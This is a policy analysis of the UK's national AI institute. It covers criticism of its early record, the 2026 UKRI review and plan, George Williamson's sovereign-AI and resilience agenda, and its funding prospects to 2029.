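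Some of the commercial work is difficult to defend as the job of a national institute. It included forecasting demand for flights with British Airways and improving recommendations of Android games for Samsung. Those companies could have hired academics or consultants themselves. Such work is also a good reason not to judge the institute by leverage, because a payment from Samsung would improve the ratio even if the work added nothing the country needed.

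Chalmers's most damaging charge is that the national AI institute missed the most important development in AI. According to the essay, the institute's output did not mention language models until early 2023, and its new strategy that year mentioned them once in 66 pages. The institute's researchers replied that these models had taken the whole world by surprise. Chalmers pointed out that a widely read annual report on AI had covered them in 2019, and that British newspapers had written about OpenAI's GPT-2 the same year.

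Chalmers was similarly harsh about the institute's work on ethics and policy, much of which seemed to restate familiar problems. A former government insider told Chalmers that a piece of Covid-19 analysis that a competent team could have done in one month took the institute 18, by which time the pandemic was over. This may not be the same work as that of the Covid-19 laboratory, which the 2023 panel praised, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict, but the delay is a reason not to treat the panel's praise as typical.

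The essay relies heavily on anonymous sources, many of whom had left the institute or never worked there. Some of it was also out of date. Chalmers wrote in 2025 that the founding universities had a majority on the board and veto rights. They did have more seats at the time, but the institute's new constitution of 2024 had probably removed the veto. By June 2025, according to the institute's annual report, the board had as many independent trustees as university trustees, and the chair had a casting vote.

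Chalmers made an exception for defence and security, which had its own team and research agenda, and singled out the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. The reason was what the institute could add to work done elsewhere. Chalmers argued that a public body has obvious advantages in working with intelligence agencies, whereas think tanks can write about ethics, and universities with links to hospitals are better placed to do health research. If ministers reconsidered the institute, Chalmers thought they should keep the centre, possibly as a sister organisation to the government's AI Security Institute.

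### The reply

The institute does not seem to have answered the essay point by point. Its general defence, as Packer reported in August 2025, was that it could deliver innovation on a level that individual universities could not. Its earlier answer to criticism over language models was weaker. In 2023 Adrian Smith, then chief executive, listed briefings for officials, training, roundtables and media interviews, but gave little idea of what difference they had made.

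The 2023 panel made a better case for keeping the institute. It noted that companies and overseas researchers valued having a "one-stop shop", and it singled out the institute's research engineers, who turn academic methods into working software. The panel called this group and a related team resources "that no university and few commercial firms could match". Universities tend to struggle to keep such people on short research grants, so a permanent team is one of the more convincing examples of additionality.

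Much of the criticism also concerns the institute's first eight years. Since then it has given up most of its old projects and produced a small language model. The money it spent in 2019 can't be recovered, so a decision about whether to close it now should depend on what the remaining grant could buy elsewhere. The critics are less convincing on that question.

Giving the money to universities is the simplest alternative. Research councils typically pay about 80% of the full cost of a university project and the university finds the rest, so EPSRC might get more research for each pound. But Chalmers blamed the universities for the institute's failures and thought they had been slow to take deep learning seriously. If he is right, giving them the grant would fund many of the same people to continue as before. Universities are also short of money. The National Audit Office reported that Research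 England, the part of UKRI that funds English universities, estimates they need about £5.6 billion to restore their research facilities.

A new laboratory might do better, but the government would have to recruit staff and build partnerships from scratch, when AI companies pay far more than public bodies. Keeping only the defence work looks more practical. UKRI's panel recommended something fairly close to this in 2026, but it wanted the existing charity to do the work.

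On balance, the critics have shown that the institute was often poor value in its early years, at least as the leader of British AI research, but not that closing it now would be cheaper or better than reforming it.

### What the EPSRC framework measures

UKRI did not say in April 2026 what the value for money framework should measure, and EPSRC and the institute do not appear to have published one by early December. So when Times Higher Education reported in November that a review had found "positive progress" on value for money, outsiders had no agreed standard for judging that progress.

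The 2023 review gives some idea of what EPSRC might include. Its panel wanted EPSRC to track whether the institute was working with people across the country, carrying out its strategy and doing research that no single university could do. It also wanted EPSRC to compare the institute's income and spending with a five-year plan, including the outside money the institute expected to attract.

Whether the institute does research that no single university could do is the most useful of these measures and the hardest to apply. EPSRC could ask outside scientists to judge, before a project starts, who else could do it and what would happen if the institute did not. For secret defence work, those scientists would need security clearance. EPSRC could also ask customers such as the Ministry of Defence which tools they were still using two years later, which would be better evidence of effectiveness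 than the value of the original contract.

Regular reporting can be simple. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, another part of UKRI, uses a quarterly form to collect figures and written evidence from a network of creative-technology laboratories, and the National Audit Office cited the form as good practice. EPSRC would need to be careful about which figures it rewarded, because making leverage the main target would give the institute a reason to seek more customers like Samsung.

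## The new plan and the progress reported by late 2026

In April 2026 UKRI gave the institute until September to produce a plan for carrying out the review's recommendations, along with critical success factors for judging it. An independent assessment was to follow. By early December the institute had a new chief executive and a new mission statement, and a review had reportedly found progress on value for money. It was unclear whether the institute had finished the plan on time.

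### George Williamson and the September deadline

George Williamson took over as chief executive in 2026, after running the government unit that builds devices for Britain's spy agencies, according to Stan. He probably already knew some of the institute's most important customers and was used to asking whether an agency could use what his engineers made. The academic side of the job may be harder for him, because a unit like that works largely in secret, while the institute relies on academics who need to publish.

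Williamson was due to start in May, which left him four or five months to write the plan without a settled team. The board had only an interim chair, Vanessa Lawrence, and the Alan Turing Institute was still recruiting trustees. The institute has also advertised for a chief scientific officer.

On 25 September the Alan Turing Institute also began looking for a head of engineering. The job advertisement, *Chief Technology Officer*, promised the successful candidate direct influence over the institute's strategy and "the authority to shape what comes next". Applications closed on 24 October, so the person appointed could not have helped write a plan due in September. The plan may have left the engineering to be worked out later, or the institute may expect to revise it.

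UKRI had promised to "support" the institute in developing the plan and success factors. This was sensible, because the institute would gain little from a plan that its funder then rejected. But it also meant that the assessor would be judging a document UKRI had helped to produce. If UKRI alone chose the assessor, the assessor would not be fully independent.

UKRI also did not specify what the critical success factors should measure. For the institute's research on protecting power grids, for example, a useful factor might be whether a grid operator has adopted the institute's security tests by a certain date. Publication of the tests would be a much weaker factor, because the institute could publish them without anybody using them.

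It is unclear whether the institute met the September deadline, or whether it has published the plan or the success factors. Some of the plan may have to stay secret if it covers work for the intelligence agencies. That would not justify withholding all of it, since the review asked for transparent prioritisation.

### What the institute now wants to do

The institute's recruitment is the best public evidence of its intentions. In its advertisement for a chief technology officer, it gave its mission as "to secure the UK's national resilience for the age of AI". It wants to work with government and other national bodies to build tools and skills that help the country "understand, withstand and respond to" a changing world.

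This is a single mission, as UKRI's panel had asked, but the wording is not quite the panel's. The panel wanted resilience, security and defence at the core, and the institute's statement names only resilience. Defence has certainly not gone away, as the institute's other advertisements from 2026 make clear:

| Post | Date | How the institute described its work |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Closed 27 July | AI for sovereign capability and national resilience, across defence, national security, climate and critical infrastructure |
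| Chief technology officer | Posted 25 September | National resilience, with no list of subjects |
| Distinguished scientist | Posted 23 October | "Mission areas" in environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research |

The institute was still describing several mission areas in late October, a month after it had published its single mission. These could be departments that all serve the same purpose, or the wording could be out of date, since large organisations often keep old wording in their job advertisements. But the institute could also be running much the same programme under a new description.

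"National resilience" is broad enough that even the institute's work on digital hearts might qualify, since Williamson listed healthcare among the areas where AI is now built in. A mission helps an organisation set priorities only if it excludes some work, so the institute would need a second, narrower test to decide which resilience projects to fund.

In October, The Alan Turing Institute advertised for a scientist to lead research on language models and asked for a research agenda that fits its "Transformative Resilience Goals". It did not list these goals, but the capital letters suggest that it had agreed on a formal set by 23 October. This is the strongest sign that the planning ordered by UKRI had produced something. The goals may be part of the September plan, and the success factors may measure progress towards them, but the institute did not state either connection in the advertisement.

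The advertisements are more specific about how the institute wants to work. UKRI's panel had told it to strengthen delivery, which is largely the chief technology officer's job. The officer will be responsible for turning prototypes into software secure enough for customers to use every day, setting standards for engineering and testing, and advising on whether to build computing systems, buy them or share a partner's. The institute hopes to attract someone from a leading AI company or a large computing centre. It did not publish the salary, but this may be difficult on a charity's budget.

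The scientist's job will similarly require applying research to "real operational problems", sometimes in classified settings, and redirecting the team as national priorities change. That flexibility is useful to a government that wants help quickly, but less attractive to researchers, who may need several years to make progress on a difficult problem and have already seen the institute drop dozens of projects.

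### The finding of "positive progress"

On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education reported that a midterm review had found the institute was making "positive progress" in achieving better value for money for the taxpayer. In the subheading, it called this an "academic review" that had found the institute to be on the right trajectory after a turbulent period.

This is much warmer than UKRI's April verdict of "not yet satisfactory", but the two are compatible, because an organisation can be improving and still fall short of the standard. "Progress" and "trajectory" both imply that the institute has some way to go, without indicating how far.

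This review is harder to identify. Its name suggests the April review, which UKRI also called a midterm review. The panel's full report may have come out in November, with more generous wording than UKRI's April summary. "Academic review" would fit a panel mostly of academics.

The story's timing and tone suggest that it referred instead to the independent assessment UKRI had promised. It appeared about two months after the plan was due. The 2023 review took about seven months, but assessing a single plan would be less work. The five-year grant also reached its midpoint at the end of September 2026, so a journalist could reasonably call an assessment that autumn a midterm review. The phrase "right trajectory" also fits an institute that has been told to change and has started doing so.

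One difficulty with this second reading is that UKRI had promised an assessment of the plan and its success factors. Judging progress on value for money is a different task because it requires evidence of what the institute has spent and achieved. An assessor might have covered both. A third review could also have been carried out for EPSRC as part of its normal oversight of the grant.

Who deserves credit for the progress depends on when it was assessed. If the finding comes from the April panel, the progress happened before Williamson arrived and probably reflects the decisions of his predecessor, Jean Innes, and the interim chief executive, Mark Girolami, who between them had closed old projects, cut jobs and brought in a new finance system. The finding would then not be evidence about the new plan. If it comes from an autumn assessment, it is the first outside evidence that the reforms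 UKRI demanded are working, although Williamson would have had only about half a year to make a difference.

Either way, the finding is encouraging for the institute, but it should not carry much weight until readers can see what the reviewers measured. The institute had been trying to spend less, but a finding that government departments or companies were getting more use out of its research would have been more impressive.

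The institute's accounts for the year to March 2026 could appear around the end of 2026, since the trustees approved the last set in December 2025. They should show whether the institute has reduced its £9.2 million deficit, but they will not cover any of Williamson's time in charge.

### AI that Britain can use without permission

Williamson set out his main argument in an interview with the Guardian, which Stan summarised on 10 October 2026. He pointed out that AI is now built into defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare. Much of that AI comes from abroad, and the supplier or its government can cut it off. In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to the best models from the American company Anthropic. Williamson said that "political and commercial pressures" could interrupt access again, and concluded that Britain should have some AI that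 it does not need anyone's permission to use.

Williamson warned against depending "solely" on systems that Britain cannot inspect or control, which would still allow the use of American models when they are available. He accepted that the institute could not match the budgets of the big AI companies, but suggested it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups without "trying to copy what frontier labs are doing".

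The argument is strongest for tasks that a small model can do well, such as answering the health questions on which the institute tested its laptop-sized model in 2025. A hospital could run such a model on its own computers and keep using it whatever the US government did. For harder work, such as finding unknown flaws in a power station's software, a small model might be a poor replacement for the one that had been cut off, though it would still be better than nothing in an emergency.

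Start-ups are a slightly odd choice of first customer, because Williamson was worried about hospitals, the armed forces and infrastructure, and a small company is not critical to the nation in the same way. He may have been thinking of start-ups that sell to those bodies. Start-ups are also more likely than large firms to want a cheap model they can adapt.

Britain could get some of the same protection without training its own models, by using the open-weight models that several developers release. Anyone may download the trained parameters of these models, and once a British organisation has a copy, the developer cannot switch it off. But a foreign open-weight model would not meet Williamson's other concern, which was being able to inspect the system. Users can test the model but usually cannot see all its training data, so they may miss a bias or a hidden weakness. The developer might also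 stop releasing new versions. A "nationally owned" model need not be open-weight, and in Stan's report of the interview, Williamson did not say whether the institute would let the public download its models.

Owning the model would still leave Britain dependent on foreign suppliers for the advanced chips the institute would need to train it. But a small model needs fewer chips, and an organisation can keep using the ones it already has.

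The October advertisement describes the technical work in more detail. The new scientist will oversee the whole process of making a model, starting with data that the institute has a legal right to use. The work then moves to "medium-scale pre-training", the initial training on a large body of text, and then to reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers. The team will also work on distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and on fitting models onto devices with little computing power. If the larger model is foreign, Britain would need access to it to train the small model, but could then run the small model without it.

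The institute also justified this research by saying that relying on outside models limits Britain's ability to examine the most advanced systems closely enough for AI safety. Building its own models would help a little, because researchers could study the inside of a model at every stage of its training and learn methods that might work on larger ones. But they still could not examine the inside of the American systems that the British public uses unless the companies let them.

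Safety does not seem to be Williamson's main interest. He told the Guardian he had not seen convincing evidence behind the percentages that some people in the industry quote for the risk of AI wiping out humanity. The government has a separate AI Security Institute, so he may be content to leave most of that subject to it.

Nearly all of this is still a proposal. The institute has budgeted for a permanent scientist and expects that person to lead a team of researchers and engineers. But it expects the scientist to "help secure" money, data and computing power, so it probably does not have everything it needs. Its whole core grant for 2026–27 is £20 million. Applications for the post closed on 22 November, and the new scientist is unlikely to have started by early December.

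The work on critical infrastructure is further along. In its July advertisement for a chair, the Alan Turing Institute named the protection of critical national infrastructure as one of its four main areas. Williamson told the Guardian that the focus on resilience would range from protecting critical systems to detecting disinformation backed by foreign states. The institute had already published research on disinformation and had set out its cyber-defence mission in October 2025. Williamson is therefore giving more prominence to programmes he inherited, which is a quicker way to show results than starting new ones.

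### The new government and the money after 2029

Britain also changed prime minister in 2026. *UKRI, transformed* (2026), a Research Agenda event listing, describes the new government, led by Andy Burnham, as "asserting its views on research" and mentions its ambitions for devolution.

UKRI has reorganised its budget into four new "buckets" and scrapped whole budget lines, and researchers have complained loudly. The changes could affect the institute's smaller grants from UKRI's councils. The core grant should be safer because EPSRC has already committed to it year by year.

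There is no clear evidence that the new government has changed the institute's remit or the size of that grant, in the October Budget or elsewhere. The main change so far is the July split of responsibilities between the department that oversees UKRI and the Cabinet Office, which handles AI strategy. The split may matter less than it first appears, because the two departments evidently work together on at least some AI policy. The AI minister's October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), came from both jointly.

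Williamson's argument also fits advice from the government's own advisers. On 19 October the Council for Science and Technology, whose 2013 letter led to the institute's creation, urged ministers to develop an AI sovereignty plan. It warned that Britain otherwise risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

SC Media UK's undated article *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* valued the government's plan at £1.1 billion, 11 times the institute's five-year grant. Even a small share would transform the institute's research on language models. But it may not get any, because companies and universities will also want the money, and ministers could decide that chips and data centres are more urgent than another model.

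After the current financial year, EPSRC is due to pay the institute another £43 million before the grant ends in March 2029. UKRI does not appear to have announced any core funding beyond that. Peter Kyle had said a funding review might happen in 2026, but ministers do not seem to have published the result of one.

UKRI might not have to wait for the next government spending round to extend the grant. Its current budget settlement runs to March 2030, a year after the institute's grant ends, so EPSRC could in principle fund at least one more year from that settlement. However, a one-year extension would bring back the short-term funding that the 2023 panel had called harmful.

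If EPSRC keeps to a review every five years, the next full one is due in 2028. Last time, the Chancellor announced the funding only weeks before the new grant began. On the same timetable, the institute would not know its funding for April 2029 until March of that year. Williamson will be trying to hire senior scientists and engineers into permanent jobs well before then.
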